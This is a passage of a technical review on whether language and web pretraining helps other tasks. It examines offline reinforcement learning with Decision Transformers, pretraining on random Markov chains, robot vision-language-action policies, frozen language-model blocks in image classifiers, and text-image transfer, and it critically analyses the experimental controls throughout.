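Takagi thinks GPT-2 had already acquired "context-like information" from text and used it to make up for the missing history. Two further analyses seemed to support this. In the first, Takagi replaced one of the random network's twelve blocks with the corresponding block from GPT-2 and trained the hybrid on Hopper without context. Learning sped up with every block except block 1. The second measured how far back attention reaches on average. Early in fine-tuning, this distance stayed almost the same in most of GPT-2's blocks but changed considerably in the random network.

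A simpler explanation for the Hopper result is that training failed to get started. The score of −0.2, slightly worse than random actions, looks more like that than like an agent that lacked information. History may matter little, because a walker's current joint angles and speeds provide most of the information a controller needs. HalfCheetah and Walker2d scored about the same with one time step as with 20, even from random weights, and Reid and colleagues found no benefit from extending the input from 20 steps to 60. If history is not needed, GPT-2 did not have to make up for its absence. The block swaps are also consistent with a training failure, since almost any pretrained block was enough to get training going. Takagi used a single random seed and says the findings need checking with many more, so the Hopper failure could even be one unlucky run.

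The same analysis offers a reason for ImageGPT's collapse. Both Reid and colleagues and Takagi used gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, here 0.25. ImageGPT's gradients were so large that clipping reduced nearly all of them to the same length. Most of their original length came from the first layer normalization, so clipping left only small gradients for the rest of the network. If this is right, the failure came more from the training settings than from the mismatch between images and movement that Reid and colleagues proposed. ImageGPT also has twice as many layers as GPT-2, so the two networks differ in more than their pretraining data.

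### Random tokens in place of Wikipedia

Both experiments compared text with images, but neither tried pretraining on meaningless data. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaced Wikipedia with the output of a random Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one.

Their chain has 100 states, each serving as a token. For every state, the team drew 100 numbers from a uniform distribution and used softmax to turn them into probabilities for the next state. With only three states, draws of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 would give probabilities of 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31. The chain starts in a random state and moves according to these probabilities, and the transformer learns to predict the next state. If the draws lie between 0 and 1, the most likely next state is at most 2.7 times as probable as the least likely, so the sequence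 contains very little to learn.

An even simpler version draws each token independently, with all 100 equally likely, so earlier tokens don't help predict later ones.

The team used Reid and colleagues' code and the small Decision Transformer. They added three datasets for Ant, a four-legged body, to the original nine, and ran every condition with 20 seeds. They reported the average of the last four evaluations rather than the best score, which avoids using the simulator to choose a stopping point. The spread in the table is the standard deviation across seeds, averaged over the 12 datasets.

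| Pretraining data | Average final score | Spread across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 5.4 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 | 5.6 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 | 5.1 |
| Random Markov chain | 73.6 | 4.9 |

Pretraining on Wikipedia helped, but pretraining on random tokens from a Markov chain helped at least as much. The chain used 20,000 pretraining updates, compared with 80,000 for Wikipedia, and 3% of the computation. Even 1,000 updates on the chain raised the average score to 70.5. Making the chain more like language did not raise the score further. The average was 71.8 when each state depended on the previous five instead of one, and 72.4 when the vocabulary was enlarged to 100,000 states.

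Individual runs varied widely. On Hopper medium-replay, the standard deviation was 10.6 points without pretraining and 13.6 with Wikipedia, so a comparison with three seeds could easily favor either one. The table's averages cover 20 seeds and 12 datasets, which reduces the uncertainty. If the runs are independent, the difference between any two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points, based on the standard deviations for the separate datasets. Wikipedia's lead of 2.2 points over no pretraining is then nearly four standard errors, and the chain's lead of 3.7 points over Wikipedia is about six. The 1.4-point lead of independent tokens over Wikipedia is less certain, but there is no sign that Wikipedia was better.

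Hopper, the body where text had seemed most useful, again showed some of the largest gains. On its medium-expert dataset, the score rose from 81.0 without pretraining to 94.0 with Wikipedia and 98.7 with independent random tokens.

Pretraining on random sequences also helps a learner without attention. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) trains a feedforward network to estimate each action's future return, and keeps its estimates low for actions that are not in the recordings. The New York University team generated random sequences of states and actions, gave each state and action a fixed random vector, and trained the network to predict the next state's vector. Five minutes of this pretraining on one graphics processor raised CQL's average score from 78.0 to 84.9. With 1,000 states and actions instead of 100, the average reached 85.6. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah medium-expert, from 35.9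 to 66.2. Pretraining on independent random data raised the average to 83.7.

The team's analysis shows how little the network has to learn from independent data. The pretraining loss is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_t\lVert f_\theta(s_t,a_t)-s_{t+1}\rVert^2,$$

where $f_\theta(s,a)$ is the network's prediction. For each pair of state and action, the prediction with the smallest loss is the average of the states that followed that pair in the data. When the states are independent, these averages are all close to the same point, so an ideal network would give almost the same output whatever its input. Training toward this nearly empty goal still prepared CQL for control. The team suspects that pretraining makes the later optimization smoother, rather than supplying features that control can use.

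This is hard to reconcile with the idea that text pretraining helps because language and movement share a sequential structure. Independent tokens have no such structure, and CQL cannot attend to a history. The benefit in the small Decision Transformer can therefore be explained without appealing to language. This does not directly refute Takagi, who studied a network about 140 times larger, and GPT-2 may well retain something more from its text pretraining.

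### Very small datasets

A larger language model might matter more when there are few recordings to learn from. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called LaMo to exploit this. LaMo starts from GPT-2 and freezes its pretrained matrices. It then applies low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a frozen matrix $W_0$ with

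$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and only these two are trainable. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a $B$ with eight columns and an $A$ with eight rows contain 12,288 numbers in place of 589,824. LaMo uses LoRA in the attention layers, and only 0.7% of its transformer is trainable. It also replaces the linear input and output layers with small nonlinear networks, and can keep a text-prediction loss throughout fine-tuning.

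Shi and colleagues also reran both the Decision Transformer and the method of Reid and colleagues, averaging scores over the last 20,000 of 100,000 steps. Their results add a fourth comparison on the full medium datasets. Each table entry gives the score without text pretraining, then the score with it.

| Experiment | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues, Wikipedia, 3 seeds | 67.6, 82.1 | 42.6, 43.3 | 74.0, 77.8 |
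| Takagi, GPT-2 | 67.7, 79.5 | 48.6, 48.4 | 71.0, 71.2 |
| Shi and colleagues, Reid's method, 3 seeds | 60.9, 75.4 | 42.6, 41.9 | 70.2, 67.4 |
| *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wikipedia, 20 seeds | 58.2, 58.4 | 42.4, 42.6 | 70.4, 70.8 |

Three of the experiments found a gain of 12 to 15 points on Hopper and little or nothing on the other bodies. The experiment with the most seeds found no gain even on Hopper. The choice between best and final scores cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Shi and colleagues also used late scores. The experiments also differ in their networks and training settings. All the experiments found that, with plenty of medium-quality data, text pretraining does almost nothing for HalfCheetah and at most a little for Walker2d.

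With less data, the gains were much larger. Shi and colleagues trained on 0.5%, 1% and 10% of each medium dataset. Over the nine conditions, LaMo averaged 57.4, Reid and colleagues' method 51.4, CQL 51.3 and the Decision Transformer 39.4. On Walker2d with 0.5% of the data, LaMo scored 66.9 and the Decision Transformer 16.7, but with 10% they scored 70.4 and 70.2. Hernandez and colleagues also found larger gains with less data when transferring from English to Python.

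LaMo's other changes also contribute to the gap between it and the Decision Transformer, and their effect can be large. In Kitchen, a simulation in which a robot arm earns reward only for completing tasks such as opening a cabinet, Reid and colleagues' method did worse than no pretraining. It scored 21.7 on one full dataset, compared with 52.8 for the Decision Transformer and 64.2 for LaMo.

To isolate the role of language, Shi and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's design on either ordinary or shuffled Wikipedia text, then used each in place of GPT-2 in LaMo. Both networks did about as well as the Decision Transformer, and both fell short of LaMo on some tasks. Shi and colleagues conclude that a better language model is better preparation for control. The result suggests that GPT-2's pretraining has some value beyond that of generic pretraining, but GPT-2 also trained on much more text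 and for longer. The result does not show that word order accounts for GPT-2's advantage, since the network trained briefly on ordinary text also fell short. It would be useful to add pretraining on random Markov chains to this comparison, because GPT-2 looks strongest when data is scarce.

LaMo also gives some support to Takagi's account of the image model. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with ImageGPT and tested it on Atari games, the ImageGPT version averaged 113.6, close to the Decision Transformer's 117.7 and far below LaMo's 165.6. It failed almost completely in only one of the six conditions, Pong with 10% of the data. Image pretraining did not help on average, but with most of the weights frozen it no longer ruined training on every task.

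### Language models that also read the task

Newer systems describe the agent's task in words, which makes the value of pretraining harder to isolate. Pretraining can help a model understand instructions without making it any better at control. Robot policies built on vision-language models raise the same problem.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used one language model both to generate extra recordings from task descriptions and to control the agent. They tested this system, LaMA-DT, on 30 tasks for a simulated robot arm, with 1% of the usual data. It succeeded 38.4% of the time with mostly expert recordings, compared with 22.4% for the best earlier method. When half the recordings came from weaker controllers, the rates were 15.7% and 12.8%. Language pretraining alone cannot account for these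 differences, because LaMA-DT also differs from the earlier methods in its access to descriptions and the amount of data it trains on.

The same group ran more informative controls on another system, CoTA-DT, in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). CoTA-DT has to perform new tasks without any recordings of them. They trained it on recordings of related tasks, each with a description such as "rotate faucet clockwise". A small encoder summarises the agent's recent behaviour in 64 numbers, and training aligns this summary with the description. For a new task, the system works backward from the description to a starting summary, which it gives to the policy. Llama 3.2 1B, with frozen weights and LoRA, processes the descriptions and outputs the actions.

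The controls change the network that chooses the actions, the network that reads the descriptions, or both. The table shows mean returns over five seeds, with standard deviations. Meta-World is a set of robot-arm tasks, and in Point-Robot the agent must move to a target on a plane. Higher returns are better on both. Point-Robot returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Network choosing actions | Network reading descriptions | Meta-World | Point-Robot |
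|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama, 1 billion weights | The same Llama | 1292.5 ± 28.2 | −7.9 ± 0.4 |
| Llama design with frozen random weights and LoRA | The same random network | 916.8 ± 36.0 | −11.2 ± 0.6 |
| Small transformer trained from scratch, 0.6 million weights | Pretrained CLIP | 1218.2 ± 37.6 | −8.4 ± 0.5 |
| T2DA-T, an earlier system | Pretrained CLIP | 1103.5 ± 36.3 | −8.7 ± 0.3 |

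The networks in the first two rows have the same size and design, but the pretrained one scores 376 points higher on Meta-World, so network size does not explain CoTA-DT's success. However, the random network also reads the descriptions with random weights, so the 376 points reflect both better control and better reading.

Much of the pretrained Llama's advantage over the random one could come from its ability to read the descriptions. The small transformer's policy had no pretraining and less than a thousandth of Llama's weights, yet with CLIP to read the descriptions it closed 80% of the gap between the two Llamas. The remaining 74 points could come from the policy's pretraining, its size, or the way Llama reads the descriptions. The random Llama may also have done worse partly because its weights were frozen, since LoRA can adjust its random features only slightly, while training can change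 all of the small transformer's weights. Testing a randomly initialised Llama policy with CLIP as its reader would help to separate these effects.

Other results suggest that the descriptions matter. When Zhao and colleagues removed the training that aligns behaviour with descriptions, the Meta-World return fell by 424 points, to 868.0. Replacing Llama with the small transformer and CLIP lowered it by only 74. They also tried smaller pretrained language models in place of Llama. One of these, GPT-2, scored 1186.7 on Meta-World, no better than the small transformer that had learned control from scratch. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they have the same weakness as Reid and colleagues' early stopping.

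## How much do robot policies owe to models trained on web text and images?

In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) tried to separate how much a language model helps with reading instructions from how much it helps as a starting point for control. They used VirtualHome, a simulated home where a goal might be to put two apples in the fridge. Their policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, started from GPT-2 and learned from 20,000 demonstrations by a planning program. Its input was the goal, the visible objects and its past actions, mostly written in English. In the hardest test, the parts of each goal had never occurred together in training. Training goals included plates and fridges, for example, but never a plate in a fridge.

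The main gain of 43.6% on these new combinations is over simpler networks that were not transformers, so it combines the effects of network design and pretraining. Li and colleagues tested three possible causes by removing each one: English input, sequential input, and pretrained weights.

Researchers removed the English from the instructions by replacing every word with a number and training new embeddings for the numbers. In another version, they swapped each word for a random one, which turned the instructions into nonsense. The success rate on new combinations was 57.8% with numbers, 58.8% with nonsense and 58.2% with ordinary English. English helped somewhat when data was scarce. With 500 demonstrations, the success rate was 22.2% with English, compared with 18.0% and 18.6% for the other versions.

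To remove the sequence, they averaged the goal, the history and the observations into one vector each. Success on new combinations fell to 2.0%. But averaging also discards information, such as which object goes where, so this test does not isolate the value of sequential input.

Without pretrained weights, the same network scored 47.0% on new combinations, 11.2 points less than with GPT-2's weights. On familiar kinds of task it did slightly better without them (90.8% against 87.6%), so pretraining helped the policy generalise but not fit its training data. The version with numbered words kept nearly all of the advantage on new combinations, which suggests that most of it came from the body of GPT-2 and not from the meanings of words such as "fork". A useful further control would be pretraining on random sequences, which matched pretraining on Wikipedia in the walking experiments.

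### From a camera image to a movement

Most newer robot policies also take images as input. A vision-language model adds a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts an image into patches and turns them into vectors, which the language model processes together with text tokens. Developers train vision-language models on images and text from the web. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a vision-language model and trained to output movements. Brohan and colleagues introduced an early example, RT-2, in 2023.

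Suppose the instruction is to pick up a carrot. The vision encoder converts the camera image into vectors, and the embedding layer does the same for the words. Some policies also use the joint state, the current positions of the robot's joints, which they can feed directly to the part that outputs actions. The transformer combines the image and the instruction, and the policy outputs an action. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, write an action as seven numbers,

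$$a_t=(\Delta x,\Delta y,\Delta z,\phi,\theta,\psi,g),$$

where the first three move the gripper, the next three rotate it, and $g$ opens or closes it.

A model can produce these numbers as discrete action tokens. The designer divides the range of each number into bins and gives every bin a token. If the range runs from −5 to 5 centimetres in bins of one millimetre, a movement of 3.12 centimetres falls in the 82nd bin. The model predicts that bin's token as it would predict a word, and the robot moves by the bin's middle value, 3.15 centimetres. RT-2 and the later open model OpenVLA use discrete tokens. OpenVLA reassigns rarely used words to the bins, which discards their old meanings. Grover and colleagues instead have the model write each number digit by digit, so that it can reuse what it learned about numerals.

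The alternative is a separate action head, a small network that outputs the numbers directly. In the design of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, a trainable query vector follows the instruction, and the head reads the transformer's output at that position:

$$\text{action}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{VLM}(\text{image},\text{instruction},\text{query})).$$

Here VLM is the vision-language model and MLP is a small feedforward network. More elaborate heads start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over several steps. A head usually outputs a short sequence of actions. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes a new image and repeats.

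*StarVLA-α* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of producing actions from the same vision-language model. On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of 24 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, the success rate was 45.0% with discrete tokens and between 48.9% and 53.8% with the three kinds of action head. Adding the robot's joint state as an input helped mainly when data was scarce. On RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, it raised success from 50.3% to 60.8% with 50 demonstrations per task, but made no difference with another 500 varied demonstrations per task.

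### Training the same networks from scratch

To measure how much robot policies gain from web pretraining, Zhang and colleagues (2026), Ye and colleagues (2026), and Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026, *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*) each replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the whole network on robot data alone.

The table reports scores on several simulated benchmarks. In Calvin, a policy trains on three versions of a tabletop scene and is tested on a fourth with different colours. Its score is the average number of tasks completed in a chain of five. In SimplerEnv Bridge, a policy trains on recordings of a real robot arm and is tested in simulation. LIBERO consists of single-arm tabletop tasks, and Libero-10 is its set of ten long ones. All scores except Calvin's are success rates in percent.

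| Comparison and pretrained model | Benchmark | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Calvin | 1.77 | 4.06 |
| | SimplerEnv Bridge | 18.2 | 46.8 |
| Lin, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 4B | Libero-10 | 66.6 | 92.4 |
| | SimplerEnv Bridge | 19.4 | 45.8 |
| | RoboCasa-GR1 | 20.3 | 49.5 |
| Ye and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 4B | LIBERO | 77.5 | 97.8 |
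| | SimplerEnv Bridge | 24.8 | 70.2 |
| | RoboTwin | 65.6 | 88.7 |
| | RoboCasa-GR1 | 28.8 | 57.3 |

Pretraining raised every success rate by 20 to 45 percentage points, far more than text pretraining added for simulated walkers with plenty of data. Lin, Huang and colleagues also found gains of 22 to 23 points with a larger action head. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues' SimplerEnv scores each come from 96 trials, which gives a standard error of about five points.

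The random networks may still have been weak baselines. Zhang and colleagues searched for a good learning rate using pretrained models, then applied the same settings to the random ones. The chosen rates, 0.00002 and 0.00005, are typical for fine-tuning but low for training from scratch. Rothermel and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 showed how much an unsuitable rate can distort such a comparison. A network with billions of weights may also be a poor choice when only robot data is available. The table therefore shows the value of pretraining for a large network under fine-tuning settings, which may overstate its advantage over the best policy trained on robot data alone.

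### Does a better vision-language model make a better robot?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the general ability of nine pretrained models, measured mostly by how well they answered questions about images, with their performance at robot control. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, but −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero-10. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, had the lowest score on Calvin and the highest on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability is a poor predictor of control.

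With only nine models, both negative correlations are compatible with no relation or even a moderate positive one. The measure of ability is also rough. Kosmos-2 and the two PaliGemma models had results on fewer tests, so the team lowered their scores to compensate.

Ye and colleagues found a clearer pattern among four pretrained models, each trained on all their benchmarks at once. On RoboCasa-GR1, Florence-2 scored 39.2%, Qwen2.5-VL 53.6%, Qwen3-VL 57.3% and the newer Qwen3.5 56.1%. These models differ more in strength, and three belong to one family, so a relation is easier to detect. The two sets of results are consistent if a very weak model limits a robot's performance but further improvements in answering questions help little.

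Training on particular skills did not reliably improve robot control either. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to point at objects in images, its pointing improved by about 20%, but its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.78. Lin, Huang and colleagues found that training a model to locate objects raised its score by 3.2 points on Libero-10 but lowered it by 1.0 point on SimplerEnv.

### What part of the gain comes from text?

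All three comparisons reset the vision encoder and the language model together, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from text. A direct test would keep the same pretrained vision encoder and compare a text-trained language model with a randomly initialized one. Text could still influence the results through the encoder, because developers often train vision encoders on captions.

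Zhang and colleagues tested PaliGemma 1 and 2, which have the same type of vision encoder but different generations of Google's Gemma language model. PaliGemma 1 scored 3.51 on Calvin and 55.3% on SimplerEnv, while PaliGemma 2 scored 3.41 and 57.3%. The newer language model made little difference, but both language models had learned from text, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of text itself.

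Zhang and colleagues also froze parts of the network during robot training. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, freezing the vision encoder lowered the Calvin score from 4.06 to 2.82, while freezing the word embeddings lowered it only to 3.87. They see vision as the main bottleneck. However, freezing shows which parts robot training needs to change, and a part may need little change because pretraining already prepared it well. The language model's layers, which hold most of the weights, also stayed trainable in both conditions.

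A policy may make little use of its instruction. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a billion weights on short movements such as lowering an object. They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and joint state fixed. The policy moved in the instructed direction in 98% of trials with the matching image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from the opposite movement. Chance would give 50%. The policy may have done worse without an image simply because that input was unfamiliar, but the conflicting image pulled its movement away from the instruction. This is probably because a demonstration contains hundreds of images and only one instruction, and the images often show what to do.

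As a remedy, Lin, Du and colleagues cut 9,560 recorded demonstrations into 33,116 short movements, each with its own simple instruction. They pretrained one version of the policy to predict the movements from the instruction and joint state alone, and another to predict them with images as well. Every version then received the same final training with images. The table gives success rates in percent. MetaWorld is a simulated benchmark, and the noise in the last column is random variation added to the camera images.

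| Extra robot pretraining | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real arm | Real arm, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7 | 92.9 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| With images | 79.8 | 94.4 | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| Without images | 83.0 | 95.3 | 81.7 | 67.5 |
| Both, mixed | 87.5 | 95.8 | 83.3 | 70.0 |

The gain from leaving out the images was largest on the real arm, where one task was to press one of four buttons and only the instruction identified the right one. With 60 trials per policy, the 33-point difference between pretraining with and without images is about four standard errors. The result is evidence that language helps in robot training, but not that web text does, since all four policies were built on the same vision-language model. It suggests that web pretraining connects words to movements only weakly, and that robot data has to strengthen the connection. *APT* (2026) addresses the same problem in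 the opposite order, by training the action module on images without instructions and adding the instructions afterwards.

Transfer from web data to these robots is less surprising than transfer to a simulated walker. The walker's network received only numbers such as joint angles and speeds, which have no evident connection to Wikipedia text. A robot told to put a carrot on a plate receives a picture and a sentence, and the web has many labeled pictures of carrots and plates.

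Web text and images contain much less information about how far to move a gripper. To test whether pretrained vision-language models already contain usable information about movement, Lin, Huang and colleagues froze the model and trained only the action head. With a small head, success was 1% or less on all three benchmarks. With a larger one, it reached 43.8% on Libero-10, still below the 68.6% that the same design achieved when trained in full from random weights. Pretraining had made movement easier to learn, but the network still had to change a great deal.

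### What robot training erases

Robot recordings cover few scenes and few ways of phrasing an instruction, so training on them can overwrite more general features learned in pretraining. Grover and colleagues tested this by rewording instructions, for instance telling the robot to grasp a can instead of picking it up. OpenVLA's success rate on the can task fell from 36.7% to 12.1%. The rate for another policy, π0, fell from 84.3% to 42.2%, even though its training had included reworded instructions. Results were mixed when they made the scenery unfamiliar by varying the background, lighting and other details. π0's average success rate over four tasks fell from 62.6% to 53.2%, but OpenVLA's rose from 35.0% to 52.4%.

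They then tried to preserve the pretrained features by placing a frozen copy of the vision encoder beside the trainable one, writing actions as digits, and drawing half of each training batch from ordinary image-and-text data. Together, these changes raised OpenVLA's average in familiar scenes from 35.0% to 78.5%, and π0's from 62.6% to 69.2%. In twelve tests on a real arm, OpenVLA's average rose from 11% to 25% and π0's from 9% to 30%.

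Some of this improvement comes from the method's added data and its different way of representing actions, rather than from preservation. The frozen encoder is the most direct test of preservation. Adding it to the other two changes raised OpenVLA's average by only 0.3 points in familiar scenes and 3.5 points in varied ones, but it raised success on the reworded instruction for picking up a can from 62.5% to 84.5%.

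Lin, Huang and colleagues trained a model to locate objects, then measured its loss of general ability before any robot training. Changing all the weights lowered its scores on two general tests by 18 points on average, while low-rank adaptation, which changes far fewer weights, left the scores almost unchanged. Robot policies built on these models succeeded 68.8% of the time with full training and 73.2% with low-rank adaptation, compared with 71.4% without the extra training. When the extra training used robot recordings instead, success on RoboCasa-GR1 rose from 49.5% to 52.0% with full training and 54.0% with low-rank adaptation. The difference between the two methods there is small enough to be partly chance.

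Extra robot data can also make a policy much worse. Ye and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL on a large collection of recordings from many robots, then fine-tuned it on RoboCasa-GR1. It scored 27.8%, against 53.8% without the extra stage. This negative transfer was about as large as the gain from web pretraining in their other experiment. The network may have lost what it learned from the web, or its weights may have adapted too closely to other robots' movements. The final score does not distinguish between these explanations.

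*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) freezes the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model during pretraining on recordings from many robots, to protect their pretrained features, then makes them trainable again for the final task. This added 3.7 points on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, and 3.4 points on tasks for a two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, lost performance when they froze the only vision encoder during the final training. A frozen encoder therefore seems to need either a trainable copy beside it, as in Grover and colleagues' design, or a later stage when it is trained too.

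## Where else does language training help, and where does it fail?

The robot comparisons could not isolate the effect of training on text. Several experiments on images, time series and raw files came closer, because the pretrained part of each network had learned only, or almost only, from text.

### Language-model layers inside image networks

In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) attached the last block of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to the end of a vision transformer, which classifies an image from its patches. They froze the block and added two linear layers to convert between the two networks' vector sizes. They trained everything else from scratch on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

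The block raised accuracy for all three sizes of vision transformer tested: from 72.1% to 73.2%, from 80.1% to 80.7%, and from 80.6% to 81.7%. Controls were run on the middle size.

| Added to the image network | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.1 |
| Feedforward layers with as many trainable weights | 80.4 |
| LLaMA block, frozen | 80.7 |
| LLaMA block, trained | 78.9 |
| Block of the same design from random weights, trained | 76.9 |

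Half of the gain came from having more trainable weights. The other half is only 0.3 points, which would need repeated runs to confirm. The random block did much worse than the frozen LLaMA block, but the random block was trained, and training made the LLaMA block worse too. It is fairer to compare the two trained blocks, and there text pretraining added 2 points. The controls do not include a frozen random block, which would be the most direct test.

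The language model also had to be large to help. Pang and colleagues repeated the experiment with blocks from OPT, a family of language models in several sizes. They used a shorter training run, in which the plain image network scored 75.3%. Blocks from the two smallest models lowered the score to about 71.6%, and a block from the largest, with 6.7 billion weights, raised it to 76.3%. The difference may not come only from better language training, because the small models needed a lower learning rate to train at all, and larger models have wider blocks, which require larger trainable layers around them.

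In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) also put a frozen language block between an image encoder and its classifier, with mixed results. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 74.1% on CIFAR-100, but rose from 58.7% to 60.0% on TinyImageNet.

The block helped most when the training data contained a misleading cue. In one set of portraits, nearly all the women were blonde and nearly all the men were not, and the test reversed this pattern. The block raised accuracy on the test from 61.3% to 75.9%. However, the language models in these experiments include CLIP, which learned from captioned images, so text alone may not explain the gain.

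Gowda and colleagues had more consistent success using language as a source of information about the classes. They trained the image network to produce similar features for images of two classes when the classes had similar written descriptions. This raised TinyImageNet accuracy to 65.6% and slightly improved both CIFAR scores. No language-model weights process the images in this method.

### Starting an image network from text weights

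Luo and Shen found that text pretraining improved their language models' accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also gave every training image a random label, so the network could only memorise. GPT-2 learned 93.9% of the random labels when it started from text-pretrained weights, compared with 34.2% when it started from random weights.

Random labels contain no information about what a photograph shows, so this advantage cannot come from knowledge of cats or aeroplanes. It suggests text pretraining makes the network easier to train. The size of the gap is less certain, because the randomly initialised network may have needed a different learning rate. With Qwen3-14B, a model about 40 times larger, the gap was between 3 and 9 points on the datasets tested.

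*Let ViT Speak* (2026) found that starting from a language model did not improve an image encoder's visual features. It trained the encoder to predict captions, starting from either the language model Qwen3-0.6B or random weights, then froze it and tested its features. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained language model can already guess much of a caption from its earlier words, so it has less need to extract information from the image.

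*Penguin-VL* (2026) describes an image encoder that also starts from Qwen3-0.6B but is trained with an additional loss that rewards preserving fine visual detail. If the explanation in *Let ViT Speak* is right, this loss should counteract the problem.

### Which kinds of text prepare a model for images?

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained 16 language models with 3 billion weights each, giving each model 30 billion tokens of a single kind of text, such as code, law, literature or food writing. They then connected each model to the same pretrained image encoder, trained it on captions and instructions, and tested it with questions about images.

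Models trained on code, mathematics or academic writing were among the best at counting objects and judging spatial relations. So were models trained on text about art or food, which contains a lot of visual description. Models trained on general web text were best at recognising objects and reading text in images, and their advantage was clearest for small and medium-sized objects.

Han and colleagues then varied the proportions. Scores improved as the share of reasoning text rose to 75%. Text describing objects, colours and positions helped at first, but adding more soon made little difference. The best blend, with about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, averaged 32.7% on the image questions, compared with 30.7% for the worst blend tested. The exact proportions matter less than the general pattern, because several other blends came within 0.3 points of the best and every run used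 the same random seed.

The benefit of reasoning text appeared with three image encoders. Perception results varied between encoders and depended more on later training with images.

At a larger scale, the team trained two models with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens each. The one trained on more code and mathematics scored 38.6% on the image questions, and the other, whose data mixture the team had chosen for language tasks, scored 37.3%. But the first model was also better at language, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) of 7.5 against 8.7, so its 1.3-point lead may reflect a better language model in general.

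These tests also reward skill at guessing answers from the question, which can look like visual ability. Han and colleagues first trained the models on the text of the image questions and answers, without the images, then trained them as usual. This "blind" stage raised both models' scores by 0.9 points, about two thirds of the gain from the better text mixture. It helped most on questions that draw on general knowledge but lowered scores for reading text and charts.

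### Does the benefit run both ways?

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from a group at Meta and Oxford, measures how text and images affect each other when one network learns from both at once. Joint training differs from reusing a finished language model, but it lets the experimenters add one kind of data while holding the other fixed. Their standard network has 2.3 billion weights. Text and images share its attention layers but have separate feedforward layers.

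In the main experiment, the team trained the network on 50 billion tokens of image data and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved the scores on every group of image questions. It also lowered the loss for generating images, even without a written prompt. This last result is the best evidence of transfer, because that task involves no text. But the networks with the most text trained on five times as much total data as those with none, so their shared layers received many more updates.

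Transfer from images to language was weak or negative. With text fixed at 50 billion tokens, adding captioned images made the network slightly worse at language, and adding image-generation data had no clear effect. Learning to describe images helped the network generate them, but learning to generate images did little to help it answer questions about them.

The team examined the second asymmetry more closely with computer-drawn scenes, removing one concept at a time from one of the two tasks. A network trained on yellow objects only in the description task could not draw them on request, and one trained on them only in the drawing task could not answer questions about them. Spatial relations, size and number transferred in part from describing to drawing. Some transfer appeared only as faster learning. When the missing colour or shape was added to the training data, networks already trained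 to draw it learned to answer questions about it sooner than networks that had never been trained on it.

Text and images helped each other more when the data was simpler. The team trained networks on equal amounts of text and images, then replaced either the text or the images with simpler data. The table shows how adding each kind of image data changed perplexity (lower is better) on ordinary web text, compared with training on the text alone.

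| Image data | Change in text perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain single-colour backgrounds | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Natural photographs | +0.075 |

Artificial text in which each word was one letter repeated several times improved image generation the most, lowering the loss by more than real web text did. The benefit disappeared when the network processed the added data but the loss on that data was not used in training.

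This resembles the offline reinforcement learning result in which pretraining on random tokens helped a Decision Transformer at least as much as pretraining on Wikipedia. Some of the benefit of the 200 billion tokens of web text in the main experiment may therefore have nothing to do with language. Pretraining on the same amount of repeated letters would show how much.

The network's design also affected whether the effect was positive or negative. When text and images shared all their weights, even the plain backgrounds and repeated letters worsened performance on both tasks, raising text perplexity by 0.272. Giving text and images separate feedforward layers instead produced the 0.211 improvement shown in the table.

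The order of training also matters for anyone who wants to reuse a finished language model. In one experiment, models trained on text alone for up to 800 billion tokens before images were introduced, and visual scores fell as the text-only phase grew longer. But the total was fixed at a trillion tokens, so models that started on images later also saw fewer of them. In a larger experiment with equal amounts of image data, introducing images after 60% of training lowered the average score on image questions only from 41.4% to 40.7%.

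After a longer text-only phase, networks also placed less of their attention on image tokens. This fits the explanation in *Let ViT Speak* that a strong language model can rely on words where it should use the image.

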